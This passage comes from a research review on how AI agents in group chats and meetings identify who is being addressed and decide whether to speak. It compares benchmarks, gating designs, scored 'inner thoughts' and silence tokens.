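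Always answering "Group" gives the right addressee 47.6% of the time. The best system, at 56.4%, was a support vector machine, a standard classifier that predates large language models. It used only the identity of the current and previous speakers, the length of the sentence, and whether the sentence contained "you" or a conjunction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a transcript, sound and video, reached 55.7%. The support vector machine had an advantage, though, because it had trained on labelled meetings from the same corpus and Gemini had not. Among the text-only models, Qwen3-14B got 52.3%. The larger Qwen3-32B got 47.3%, slightly below always answering "Group", because it too often picked an individual when the speaker was addressing everyone.

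No system predicted turn changes well. Always predicting a change is right 63.7% of the time, and the best system, Gemini, scored 68.3%. The language models were much better than the classifier, a support vector machine, at predicting the next speaker. F1 was about 50 for the text-only models and 40 for the classifier, compared with 25 for random guessing. The language models were given the whole meeting so far, while the classifier was given only the last speaker's identity.

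Twelve people did the same tasks on two of the meetings. The recording paused after each of 347 utterances, and they said who was being addressed and who would probably speak next. They named the right addressee 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini on the same utterances. Speakers addressed individuals more often in this subset, so always answering "Group" would get only 28.4%. Gemini predicted the next speaker about as well as the people did, and Qwen3-14B, which had no sound or video, did better. The twelve were not native speakers of English and watched from a fixed camera, so people sitting at the table would probably do better.

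Fukuda and colleagues also tested the models with inputs removed or added. For the gaze labels in this table, human annotators marked where each speaker was looking. The two models' scores come from different sets of meetings, so only the changes within a column are comparable.

| Input | Qwen3-14B, addressee (%) | Qwen3-14B, next speaker (F1) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, addressee (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, next speaker (F1) |
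|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.3 | 51.1 | 61.4 | 57.7 |
| Gaze labels added | 55.0 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| Earlier conversation removed | 42.5 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 25.7 |
| Sound and video removed | n/a | n/a | 59.6 | 64.8 |

The earlier conversation matters most. Without it, Gemini scored 23 points lower at identifying the addressee and predicted the next speaker no better than chance. Even one or two earlier utterances helped Qwen3-14B a great deal, and its scores on both tasks kept rising as more were added, up to about forty. An agent that sees only the latest message, or only messages containing its name, loses more than video could make up for.

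Raw video helped Gemini little, but a line of text saying where the speaker was looking did help. So the model could use gaze when it was described in text, but evidently extracted little of it from the video.

### One person or everyone?

Inoue and colleagues report a worse result, though it looks better at first. GPT-4o chose the right label for 313 of 387 turns (80.9%). The speaker addressed nobody in particular in 312 of the 387, so always answering O, the label for such turns, would have scored 80.6%.

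In the published counts, speakers singled out one listener in 75 turns. GPT-4o answered O for 60 of these, picked the right person for 9 and the wrong one for 6. An agent with that record in Pip's place would miss most of the turns addressed to it. By contrast, when the same kind of model is asked whether to speak, it readily chooses to.

Adding gaze lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.2%. It picked the right person 12 times instead of 9, but also named an addressee in 33 turns that had none, up from 8. Software estimated eye direction from video, and a simple rule then determined which listener lay in that direction. Al-Ratrout and colleagues point out that the result can't show whether the model used gaze badly or the estimates were wrong. Bad estimates were probably partly responsible, because Fukuda and colleagues got gains from hand-made labels, though the models, language and amount of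 context also differed between the two studies.

In *BEARING*, Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026) tested whether better sensors would solve the problem. They used 9,498 utterances from AMI meetings and from EasyCom, a set of conversations recorded with augmented-reality glasses in restaurant noise. A microphone array measured the direction of each voice, and the researchers marked that direction on the video frames, for instance with a red border around the person it pointed to. They then asked a language model with 27 billion parameters who was speaking and to whom.

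The marker raised the model's accuracy in identifying the speaker from 54% to 74%, and its accuracy in identifying the addressee by about two points. The model named the addressee correctly 55.2% of the time with the transcript alone and 56.3% with video and the marker. A smaller model that the researchers trained on labels from other recording sites reached 56.5%. Always answering "group" would be correct 47.2% of the time. The larger model is about a year newer than the ones Fukuda and colleagues tested, but its accuracy is in the same range.

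Most of the difficulty lies in telling whether a speaker means one person or the group. When a speaker in the AMI meetings was addressing one person, a rule based on turn-taking and attention found the right person 79% of the time. But wording, turn structure and even human-annotated gaze distinguished individual from group address with a balanced accuracy of only 56% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Gaze is a weak guide because people in a design meeting have many other things to look at, and speakers looked at their addressee in only 45% of the utterances meant for one person.

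An assistant needs exactly this distinction, since it may answer a question put to everyone but not one put to Owen.

The frequency of "group" also causes trouble in training. Lobandi and colleagues first rewarded a model only for naming the right speaker, and the resulting models called the group the addressee of 93% to 100% of utterances. A reward for the addressee doesn't automatically repair this. They used a separate classifier to estimate the probability $p(a)$ that $a$ was the addressee. When they paid the model according to that probability alone, always answering "group" earned more on average than the correct answers did (0.71 against 0.66). So they subtracted a share of how common each answer was:

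$$R(a) = \log p(a) - \beta \log q(a),$$

where $q(a)$ is how often the classifier gives answer $a$ overall. With $\beta = 0.6$, a common answer earns less and a rare one more. (They also capped the reward at 2 in either direction.) Under one training method, a baseline that rewarded the model for rating its own answers highly ended up saying "group" 98% of the time, and the model with the corrected reward 55% to 58% of the time. Its accuracy was only about three points higher, a difference that could be chance. It had stopped giving one answer to everything, but it was still wrong nearly as often.

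The study's EasyCom results give a rough idea of how well an assistant could tell when it is being addressed, because the person wearing the glasses can stand in for the agent. With video and the direction marker, the 27-billion-parameter model recognised 47.1% of the utterances addressed to the wearer. It recognised 64.7% when it also received a short text summary of the measurements, including who was looking at whom and who had just spoken.

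### Clear turns and ambiguous ones

Al-Ratrout and colleagues report much higher scores. They built 40 conversations in a virtual room, each between two people and an agent, with a language model writing the people's lines. The addressee was clear in 880 of the 1,200 turns. In 240 of these, the speaker addressed the agent by name or asked it to do a task. In the other 640, the speaker addressed the other person by name, mentioned private memories the two shared, or made small talk on the side. An agent only had to decide whether to respond or stay silent.

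Two open models, qwen3.6 and mistral-small3.2, made the right choice on 99.5% and 98.6% of the clear turns. The third, nemotron3, replied to every turn meant for it, but also to 61.9% of those meant for the other person. For example, it often replied when Tom said, "Fair enough, Robin, let's lock down those milestones." A model with 33 billion parameters can presumably tell that this is for Robin, so nemotron3 may have identified the addressee and replied anyway. The test can't confirm this because it records only whether the agent responded.

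The other 320 turns were deliberately ambiguous. In the paper's example, somebody asks, "What time does that place close?", which could be meant for the agent or for a friend. In the plan for the conversation, half of these turns were addressed to the agent. Given only the text, names and the speaker's profile, qwen3.6 matched the plan on about 56% of the turns and mistral-small3.2 on about 67%. Four people who read a sample of 35 turns matched it 54.5% of the time, no better than chance.

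The results so far fit together once the share of clear turns is taken into account:

| Test | Possible answers | Best constant answer | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Ratrout and colleagues, clear turns | agent or other person | 73% | 99.5% |
| Al-Ratrout and colleagues, ambiguous turns, no facing direction | agent or other person | 50% | 67% |
| Fukuda and colleagues, all turns | four people, group, none | 47.6% | 56.4% |
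| Lobandi and colleagues, all turns with a labelled addressee | each person, or the group | 47.2% | 56.5% |
| Inoue and colleagues, all turns | three people, or anyone | 80.6% | 80.9% |

Nobody sorted the meeting turns into clear and ambiguous ones, so the meeting scores average over both. Trained annotators of the AMI meetings agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 to 0.56, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). Fukuda and colleagues also found that people and Gemini tended to struggle in the same stretches of a meeting, often where the speaker changed frequently and everyone was taking part. Scores also depend on the number of possible answers and on the source of the lines, because a language model told to make the addressee obvious will do so more reliably than a person speaking in a meeting.

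An agent in a virtual room can get help with ambiguous turns, because the software tracks which way each person is facing. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues added one line with the speaker's facing direction, qwen3.6's accuracy rose from 56% to 99.5% if the speaker was facing the addressee. When they made the speaker face the wrong party on 120 of the ambiguous turns, its accuracy on those turns fell from 55% to 9%. The model chose the party the speaker was facing 91% of the time, and still did so 82% of the time after a warning that people often look away from the person they are talking to.

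Al-Ratrout and colleagues sensibly conclude that agents should treat orientation as one cue among others, but the misleading turns had no other cue to weigh against it. If a stranger asks when a place closes while facing Robin, Robin is the natural guess, and it is wrong only because the researchers had planned a different addressee. They did not report how well people do on these turns.

Over all 1,200 turns, the facing line cut qwen3.6's missed intervention rate from about 36% to 15%, but the published precision and recall imply that it also raised the false interruption rate from under 1% to about 7%. That is 81 more wanted replies and about 47 more unwanted ones. If a needless interruption does three times as much harm as a wanted reply does good, as assumed earlier, the added harm would outweigh the benefit. However, almost all the new interruptions come from the turns with misleading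 directions, and how often people really face the agent while talking to someone else will depend on the room.

### Address by degrees

Mori and colleagues argue that some turns are hard to label because being addressed is a matter of degree. They had three annotators label each of 3,078 turns from casual three-person conversations in Japanese. The labels were one of the three participants, everyone, "whoever", nobody, someone outside the conversation, or unknown. The annotators agreed moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52), and their disagreements were very often about whether a turn was for one person or for everyone.

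In one exchange, C looks at B and asks what they were supposed to do in Tokyo. B turns to A and asks whether there had been a plan at all. A looks at C and says, "Shopping." Two annotators decided that A was speaking to C, and the third that A was speaking to everyone. Mori and colleagues think both readings are reasonable, because the word answers C's question directly and also tells B that there had been a plan. A majority vote would record C as the only addressee.

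Their alternative gives each of the two listeners a level between 0 and 1. A turn aimed squarely at the first listener sits at the point (1, 0), a turn for both at (1, 1) and a turn for neither at (0, 0). The closer a turn's true position $\theta$ is to the point $v_c$ for a label $c$, the more likely annotator $j$ is to choose that label:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\alpha_{jc} - \lambda_c \lVert \theta - v_c \rVert^2\big).$$

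The term $\alpha_{jc}$ accounts for an annotator's tendency to favor a particular label, and $\lambda_c$ sets how sharply the label's appeal drops with distance. Fitting the model to the three annotators' choices gives an estimate of $\theta$ for each turn.

Mori and colleagues then compared how well these levels and plain addressed-or-not labels predicted each listener's behavior. The levels better predicted who spoke next, how long a listener looked at the speaker and, by a smaller margin, how many backchannels the listener gave. In the fitted model, a typical listener takes the next turn about 32% of the time at level 0 and about 58% of the time at level 1. Even a fully addressed listener often doesn't speak next, partly because both listeners can be fully addressed at once.

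The better fit doesn't prove that address itself comes in degrees. The levels use all three annotators' votes, while the plain labels discard the minority vote. Even if every turn had exactly one true addressee and annotators sometimes misjudged it, the levels would probably still predict behaviour better because they keep all the votes. An agent can use the levels either way. If Pip's level is high and everyone else's is low, the turn is close to a direct question to Pip. If Pip and two others have similar levels, the speaker hasn't singled out Pip, and it should reply only if it has something worth adding.

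### Knowing who spoke

In a typed chat, every message comes with its sender's name, but a voice agent has to work out who said what from the sound. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lot can depend on this. The benchmark plays a voice agent a recording of three people talking, with the agent as the fourth participant, and checks whether it speaks when the recording ends.

One part of it is a game for two teams, each with a leader and a follower. When a leader says a word, the follower on the other team must respond. In one recording, Mia leads Leo on the first team and Rose leads the agent on the second. If Mia says "book", the agent should respond, but if Rose says it, Leo should respond and the agent should stay silent. The agent can tell the two cases apart only by voice. It should speak in half the tasks and stay silent in the other half, so guessing scores 50%.

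All ten real-time voice agents scored between 46% and 53%. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which process a whole recording before answering, both scored 52.7%. Agents with similar scores can behave in opposite ways. PersonaPlex responded appropriately on under 5% of tasks, counting correct silences, so it must have talked on at least 90% of the turns that called for silence. Freeze-Omni probably stayed quiet on most of those turns. It also stayed quiet when someone invited it by name to speak in another part of the benchmark.

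Two of the real-time agents, GPT-Realtime and Gemini 2.5 Live, chose correctly 76% and 68% of the time in a version of the game with one human player, so the rules were not the main obstacle. Telling agents that there might be several speakers didn't help, but giving them a written transcript with a speaker label on each line did. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.22% on transcripts without labels and 98.44% on transcripts with them, even though the labels were anonymous ("Speaker 1") and the model had to work out the names from the conversation.

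Shih and colleagues conclude that voice agents fail at working out who is speaking, not at reasoning about turns. The benchmark's design favours that result, because they kept only conversations in which a language model could name all the speakers with the labels but not without them. The jump from 49% to 98% therefore shows that a model can decide correctly once it knows who spoke, in a game where the speaker's identity settles the matter, but not how much that knowledge helps in ordinary talk. In the meetings Lobandi and colleagues studied, identifying the speaker far more often barely improved the guess about the addressee, because a project manager may be talking to anyone.

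Another of the benchmark's results complicates the explanation. Some tasks ask the agent to name the person who said a particular thing, with three people to choose from:

| System and input | Names the right speaker (chance 33%) | Right choice in the game (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, transcript without speaker labels | 27% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, transcript with speaker labels | 94% | 98% |
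| Gemini 3.1 Pro, recording | 78% | 53% |
| Covo-Audio, recording | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-Realtime, recording | 17% | 48% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually identify who had said what from the recording, but it still performed close to chance in the game. This may be because the game's turns are often a single word, which gives a model very little voice to recognise. The model may also be able to identify a speaker when asked but not use that information to decide whether to talk. Giving it speaker labels along with the recording would help distinguish these explanations.

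The recordings are also synthetic. Shih and colleagues generated the speech with software and chose clearly different voices. The recordings have no background noise, echo or pauses for thought, and nobody talks over anyone else, whereas overlapping speech takes up about a quarter of the time in the AMI meetings. A real room should be harder, at least for telling speakers apart. Covo-Audio was the best of the real-time agents at answering questions about the conversation, but when the researchers tested it on speakers with similar voices, its accuracy at naming the speaker fell from 45% to zero on 40 questions.

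In real meetings, though, faces, seats and separate microphones provide some help in identifying the addressee. When Fukuda and colleagues replaced the manual transcripts with automatic ones that got about a quarter of the words wrong, Qwen3-14B's accuracy at identifying the addressee fell by only one point. But every participant in those meetings wore a headset, and the researchers gave the model the correct name of each speaker. A single device in the middle of the table would have to separate the voices by itself.

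## Deciding whether to speak before deciding what to say

When a message is for everyone, or for nobody in particular, identifying the addressee establishes only that an agent may speak. Many designs use a gate to decide whether it should. The gate may be a language model or, as in the agent Jarvis, a set of fixed rules. It usually runs before the agent has drafted anything, so its decision can't be based on what the agent would say. In other designs, the agent first drafts several thoughts in private and speaks only if one of them seems worth posting.

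### Choosing a kind of message, or none

Mao, Ting and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research built an early language model assistant that decided whether to speak before deciding what to say. The assistant, described in *Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)*, was designed to choose what to say, when to say it and to whom. It used GPT-4 to help groups with shared tasks, such as planning a course at a community centre.

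Before the chat starts, a model divides the group's topic into sub-topics. Once people are talking, an analyser runs after every few messages (three in a group of four, six in a group of eight). It marks each sub-topic as not discussed, being discussed or well discussed, updates a summary of each person's views, and counts how often and how much each person has written. An arbitrator then goes through seven strategies, by default in this order, and takes the first one whose condition holds:

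| Strategy | Condition |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | Someone has tagged MUCA by name |
| Summarise | Enough people have joined in since the last summary |
| Encourage a quiet person | Someone has written far less than average, and very little recently |
| Change the sub-topic | Fewer than half the group have discussed the current one, or most of those who did have stopped |
| Resolve a conflict | The group has finished no new sub-topic for a long stretch |
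| Chime in | A chime-in score is above 0.45 |
| Keep silent | No other condition holds |

MUCA answers direct questions at once, regardless of the schedule, but waiting periods limit most of its other strategies. In a group of four, MUCA offers no summary in the first 44 turns and then waits 48 turns before the next one. Each time it prompts a quiet person, it adds two turns to the wait before it may prompt that person again.

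In an early version of the work, Mao and colleagues gave the formula for chiming in. Let $n$ be the number of turns in a row on which MUCA has kept silent. Let $s$ be 1 if the conversation is stuck, 0.4 if it is moving but contains a problem for MUCA to address, and 0 otherwise. MUCA may chime in when

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{n+0.2}+s\right) > 0.45.$$

A stuck conversation gives a score of at least 0.5, so MUCA may speak immediately. When nothing is wrong, the score is 0.417 after one silent turn and 0.455 after two. Two silent turns alone are therefore enough to let MUCA chime in, whatever the group is talking about.

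Mao and colleagues compared MUCA with GPT-4 working from a single prompt that included an instruction about keeping silent. Both systems ran after every third message. Eight people, in two groups of four, discussed two topics each. The single-prompt version replied every time it ran, and 9 of the 16 answers to a questionnaire complained that it chimed in too much. Nobody made that complaint about MUCA, although some people thought it spoke too rarely. Users gave MUCA higher overall ratings, 69% against 38% on one topic and 64% against 53% on the other, but the two systems differed in so many ways that we can't attribute all of the difference in ratings to the arbitrator.

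The schedule saves computation, but a system that checks the chat only after every sixth message will miss some good moments to speak in between, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that once the arbitrator has picked a strategy, MUCA posts whatever the model writes, good or bad. They suggest drafting a message for every strategy and then comparing the drafts, so that part of the decision would come after the writing.

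### Keeping to a fair share of the talk

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) drops the fixed schedule. Its agent plays Mafia, a party game much like Werewolf, in a live chat with people. A few players secretly belong to the mafia, and in each round the whole group discusses its suspicions and votes someone out. Timing affects the result, as it does in Werewolf.

The agent runs in a loop with two prompts, both given to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

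1. The scheduler prompt contains the rules, the agent's secret role, every message so far with its time, and the current time. The model must output a code for "wait" or a code for "send".
2. After "wait", the loop starts again with the updated chat.
3. After "send", the generator prompt asks the model for one short message.
4. The agent waits about one second for each word, to imitate typing, and then posts the message.

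Messages that arrive during the last two steps do not affect what the agent posts, so it can repeat a point somebody else has just made, as people in a busy chat also do.

The scheduler's prompt depends on how much the agent has talked. With $n$ active players, an equal share of the messages is $1/n$. If the agent has sent less than that share, the prompt encourages it to make itself heard and be as talkative as the others. If it has sent more, the prompt tells it not to flood the discussion and to let other players have their turn. The equal share rises as players leave the game.

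Over 21 games with 64 human players, the agent sent an average of 4.28 messages in each daytime discussion, compared with 4.54 for a person. These averages are close partly because the prompt keeps pushing the agent towards an equal share of the messages. The gaps between the agent's messages had a similar distribution to those between people's messages, with slightly less variation. The agent won about as often as the human players did, both as mafia and as a bystander.

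After each game, the players tried to pick out the agent, and 59.6% succeeded. That is about four times the success rate expected from guessing, which would be about 15% in an average game of eight players. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that people struggled to detect the agent. The content of the agent's messages may have given it away more than their timing. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people, and a simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly from the text. Players rated the agent's timing 3.19 out of 5 and its similarity to a human 2.63.

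An equal share of the messages is a sensible target for a player but a poor one for an assistant. In a chat between three friends and Pip, that share would be a quarter, and the scheduler would prompt Pip to talk more whenever it fell below that.

An agent that decides to speak before it has a point to make can end up saying only that it has no thoughts yet. In a game log that Eckhaus and colleagues print with their prompts, the agent, playing as Jackie, first speaks 18 seconds after the chat opens. Eleven seconds later, the scheduler chooses "send" and the generator has to produce something, so it posts, "i dont know yet what my thoughts are still figuring it out". Another player remarks that the game has only just started.

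Eckhaus and colleagues propose two alternatives for future work. The generator could write a candidate message first and the scheduler could then decide whether to post it, or developers could train a single model to output a silence token.

### A small judge in front of a large model

Running a large model on every message takes a lot of compute when most messages need no reply. *GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to decide whether to speak and calls a large one only when the decision is yes.

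Each new message starts two small models in parallel. One, the judge, is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that reads the last 20 messages and picks one of six actions: stay silent, give emotional support, offer a suggestion, correct a fact, add background knowledge, or smooth over a conflict of tone. The other rewrites personal details in the new message so that a cloud service never receives the original. If the judge picks anything other than silence, GPT-4o writes the reply using the chosen action, up to 50 rewritten messages, and a record of how busy the chat has been.

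To train the judge, Shen and colleagues built MUIR, a collection of 2,500 segments from nearly 50 real group chats. They used 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. GPT-4o produced the original labels, and three people checked and corrected those in the test set. The researchers deliberately biased the labels towards speaking to reduce the risk of missed interventions. In the training data, for example, a segment counts as calling for speech if GPT-4o marked a reason to intervene anywhere in the segment's last five messages.

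The published score for random guessing suggests that most segments call for speech. A guesser that picks evenly among the six actions speaks five times out of six, so it would reach the reported 59% accuracy on the speak-or-silent decision only if about 64% of segments called for speech. An agent that always spoke would then be right about 64% of the time.

| System | Right speak-or-silent decision | Right reason for speaking |
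|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on MUIR | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 74% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MUIR | 54% | 81% |

GPT-4o identified the reason for an intervention nearly as well as people did, but its decisions about whether to intervene were worse than always speaking. Shen and colleagues attribute this to caution in large models. Bhagtani and colleagues found the opposite tendency in most of the models they tested, and the labels probably explain much of the difference. On MUIR, a model loses points for staying quiet during ordinary chat if the annotators thought a kind word would fit. The trained judge learned to match a policy that is deliberately eager to speak, which a particular group may not want. Training was also unreliable, since Qwen3-8B did far worse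 than the smaller 4-billion-parameter version.

A user test gives better evidence for a separate gate. Five groups of six people each chatted with a different version of GroupGPT, and all 30 people then rated every version. Removing the judge, so that the large model decided when to speak, lowered the rating for timing from 4.38 to 3.11 out of 5. The ratings for conciseness and usefulness fell by less than 0.1. The judge therefore seems to have improved the timing of messages with little effect on their quality, although only one group chatted with each version.

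GroupGPT's best-known score, 4.72 out of 5, reflects the quality of its replies much more than their timing. GPT-4 graded 300 of the assistant's replies on relevance, coherence, fluency and helpfulness, and the score is the average. GPT-4 wasn't asked whether each reply came at a good moment, and it couldn't grade replies that the assistant should have sent but didn't.

The savings are easier to assess. Developers pay for each token, a word or part of a word, that a language model processes. Shen and colleagues estimated from a sample of 500 messages that a busy group with 1,500 messages a day would use about 2 billion input tokens a year if one large model did everything, and 0.66 billion with GroupGPT. The saving comes from messages where the judge decides against replying, so a judge biased towards speaking saves less.

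A small judge can also lack context that the large model has. It reads 20 messages while the large model reads 50, so it may choose silence when the reason to speak is 30 messages back. Conversely, the judge may call for a reply when the large model has nothing to add. Shen and colleagues say that the large model could make the final decision, but their published algorithm posts a reply whenever the judge picks an action other than silence.

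### Thinking first, then deciding whether to say it

In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the conversation alone is not enough to determine who should take an open turn, one that anyone may take. They gave GPT-4o the last five messages of a group chat and asked who would write next. The model was right 70% of the time when the latest message addressed someone in particular, but only 12% of the time, about chance, when it was open to everyone. Liu and colleagues conclude that people take open turns because of what they have in mind, which is not recorded in the chat.

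Five messages may have been too few. Fukuda and colleagues found that predictions of the next speaker kept improving with more context, up to about forty earlier utterances. But even a perfect prediction of who usually speaks next wouldn't show whether an agent has anything to add.

To find out how people decide, Liu and colleagues had 24 people chat on Slack in groups of three. Afterwards, each participant went back through the log and explained what they had thought of saying at each point, and why they had or hadn't said it. The researchers found eight factors in the answers, which became the agent's scoring criteria:

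| Factor | Mentions | A reason to speak | A reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 77 | The topic touches on one's knowledge or experience | The thought has little to do with the topic |
| Information gap | 33 | Something is missing or unclear | The discussion is predictable |
| Balance | 33 | A quiet member needs drawing in | Others need room |
| Coherence | 30 | The thought follows from the last message | It would break the flow |
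| Dynamics | 30 | The conversation has paused | Others are talking or about to |
| Expected impact | 23 | The thought would take the discussion further | Someone will probably cover it later |
| Originality | 16 | Nobody has said it yet | It repeats an earlier point |
| Urgency | 14 | A mistake needs correcting now | It can wait |

The Inner Thoughts framework turns this into a cycle:

1. **Trigger.** A new message arrives, or ten seconds pass without one.
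2. **Retrieval.** The agent searches its long-term memory and its earlier thoughts for material similar to the latest message. Items it hasn't used for a while count for less.
3. **Thought formation.** A language model writes a few thoughts of under 15 words each. Some are quick reactions to the last messages, while others draw on the retrieved material.
4. **Evaluation.** For each thought, a model picks up to two factors in favour of saying it and two against, then rates the agent's motivation to say it from 1 to 5.
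5. **Participation.** The agent works out whose turn it is and compares its best score with a threshold.

The rating is an average over the model's uncertainty. If the model gives probability $p(s)$ to each rating $s$, and the agent last spoke $k$ steps ago, the score is

$$1.02^{k}\sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)\,s.$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5. The score is the weighted average of these ratings, 3.8. After five steps of silence, it rises to about 4.2, because Liu and colleagues assume that people become more eager to speak the longer they have been quiet.

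The Werewolf agent described earlier borrowed its rules for speaking from this framework, with a motivation threshold for open turns and a higher interruption threshold for other people's turns. If no thought meets the motivation threshold in an open turn, the agent may still post a quick reaction, with a probability that the designer sets.

Twelve people, in pairs, tried three settings on Slack, in a ten-minute chat for each:

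| Setting | Motivation threshold | Interruption threshold | Chance of a quick reaction otherwise | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop chatter | 4.49 | 4.8 | 70% | 4 people |
| Active contributor | 3.59 | 4.8 | 20% | 6 people |
| Selective participant | 4.09 | 5.0 | 0% | 2 people |

The non-stop chatter agent had the highest motivation threshold of the three. It talked so much because its quick reactions didn't have to pass the threshold, so raising the threshold alone won't quieten such an agent.

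Seven of the twelve liked the selective participant least, finding it passive or uninterested. They had been chatting about hobbies, travel and weekends, and the agent could offer only company, so the result may not hold for an assistant in a work channel. The active contributor also wrote more assertively than the other two, which could have led some people to prefer it. The three settings did not differ significantly on most of the detailed ratings.

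In a separate test, ten people watched replays of conversations among four AI agents and preferred the agents with inner thoughts in 82% of comparisons. The other agents spoke when a fine-tuned model predicted they would speak next, and wrote from a fixed description of their character. Because the two systems differed in both what they said and when they said it, the test can't show how much of the preference was due to timing and how much to content.

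### Scored thoughts in Werewolf

Tanaka and colleagues adapted the framework to Werewolf, where a true and relevant remark can expose the speaker's secret role, so they replaced its eight scoring factors with six. Three apply to conversation in general: relevance to the context, naturalness, and timing. The other three are specific to the game: whether the thought provides useful information, whether it helps the agent's team, and whether saying it risks a contradiction or a leak. At each trigger, the agent drafts one quick reaction and three deliberate thoughts. It may post only four messages a day and saves the last to announce its vote.

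The comparison system classified turns the same way but did not score thoughts. It spoke on its own turn, stayed quiet on other players' turns, and spoke at random 30% of the time on open turns. Ten people watched replays of 60 games between AI players, 30 with each system. On a seven-point scale, they gave the thought-scoring agents 3.9 for appropriate turns and 5.0 for engagement, and the random agents 3.3 and 4.3. The thought-scoring agents had higher averages on all six questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people said the random system seemed more natural, three chose thought scoring, and three called it a tie.

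With only ten viewers, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The result is still sobering because the elaborate procedure was compared with little more than a weighted random choice. Viewers complained that the random agents left long silences and paced their messages unevenly. The thought-scoring agents made better-supported arguments, but viewers complained that they often failed to answer direct questions.

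Tanaka and colleagues think delay caused the missed answers. Thought scoring raises the number of language model calls per message from two to five. In one game, Shion asks George to explain the basis of an accusation, and 0.2 seconds later George posts a request to another player. George's agent had started composing that message before the question arrived. To the other players, George would seem to be dodging the question, which can get a player voted out in Werewolf.

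### One chat under both designs

Suppose Dana, Owen and Ruth are back in their group chat the day before the island trip. Earlier in the week, Ruth pasted in the booking confirmation, which lists five o'clock as the closing time of the office that hands out the cottage key. The confirmation is no longer among the last 20 messages, so a gate that reads only those would not have it.

Dana asks everyone what they want to do on Saturday night. Owen then asks Ruth to pick up the key when they land at six. Ruth says she will and adds that she was horribly seasick on the last crossing.

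The table compares a plain gate with thought scoring, using the Werewolf agent's thresholds of 4.0 for an open turn and 4.3 for someone else's. The gate's decisions and the scores are invented examples of what one would expect from these designs.

| Moment | Plain gate | Pip's best private thought | Score | Thought scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's question to everyone | Speak | Suggest a board game | 2.9 | Silent |
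| Owen's request to Ruth | Silent | The key office closes at five | 4.7 | Speak |
| Ruth's seasickness | Silent | List some remedies | 4.2 | Speak |

After Dana's question, the turn is open and Pip may answer, so the gate opens and Pip has to write something. With thought scoring, Pip has only a bland suggestion, so it stays private.

Owen's request is clearly for Ruth, so the gate keeps Pip quiet, even though the friends are planning to arrive after the office closes. The thought-scoring agent retrieves the confirmation from its memory, detects the problem and interrupts. A gate with access to the same memory might also have let Pip speak, but it would first have needed to find the closing time and compare it with the ferry's arrival, which is most of the work of drafting the message.

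Ruth's remark shows how thought scoring can go wrong. A list of remedies is relevant, new and timely, so it scores well on most of the criteria. But Ruth is telling her friends a story, and they are about to tease her about it. The gate decides without considering the remedies, and it correctly keeps the agent silent.

### Cost, delay and the pull of a good thought

In a chat of 100 messages where the agent speaks ten times, the simpler Werewolf system makes 110 calls, one after each message to classify the turn and another each time the agent speaks. Thought scoring makes 410, with four after each message and a fifth each time the agent speaks, and every long pause adds more. GroupGPT makes 100 calls to its small judge, another 100 to the model that removes personal details, and only ten to the large model.

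More calls also add delay, since most steps have to wait for the previous one. Tanaka and colleagues suggest using fewer steps for messages that address the agent directly. Little would be lost, because the agent always speaks on its own turn and uses the scores only to choose between its thoughts.

A slow agent also needs a rule for messages that arrive while it is thinking. The Mafia agent ignores them and posts anyway, so its reply may be out of date. Liu and colleagues' Slack bot instead stays silent if any new messages are waiting. This avoids stale replies, but in a lively chat a message may nearly always be waiting, so the bot could repeatedly miss its chance to speak.

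The seasickness example suggests a more basic problem with scored thoughts, which is that the score measures how much the agent would want to speak rather than whether the group wants to hear from it. Liu and colleagues took their factors from people's own reasons for joining a casual chat, and the most common reason was that the topic touched on something they knew or had done. Relevance works as a filter for people because each person knows about only a few things, but it rules out very little for a language model, which has something relevant to say about almost any topic.

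Drafting several thoughts makes the agent more likely to speak when it shouldn't. If the evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly scoring an unwanted thought above the threshold, and its errors are independent, then with three such thoughts there is a 27% chance that at least one passes. The agent takes this risk after every message. The reward for having been silent increases the risk further. With that reward, a thought with a neutral rating of 3.0 passes the active contributor's threshold after ten silent steps and the selective participant's after sixteen, without becoming any more useful.

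Liu and colleagues noticed that their evaluator gave inflated scores, and found that asking for reasons both for and against speaking reduced the problem. The four-message limit in Werewolf suggests another remedy. When an agent can post only a few times a day, each message has to be worth more than the chance to speak later. A designer could set a similar limit on unprompted messages from an assistant like Pip, while leaving its replies to direct questions unlimited.

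Liu and colleagues, like Tanaka and colleagues, set their thresholds by trial and error. A designer could instead show group members a sample of the agent's private thoughts, ask which ones they would have welcomed, and work out the proportion welcomed at each score. Under the penalties assumed earlier, Pip should speak only at scores where the members welcomed more than three quarters of the thoughts.

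## Training a model to choose silence

Unlike prompts, gates and scored thoughts, training changes the language model itself. It can make silence one of the model's possible outputs, and the correct one on most turns. Whether the trained model speaks too often or too rarely depends heavily on the number of silent examples in its training data and the weight given to each.

### A token that posts nothing

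A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, often the most likely. Developers reserve one token to mean silence. If the model's first token is the silence token, the software posts nothing; otherwise, the token begins a message.

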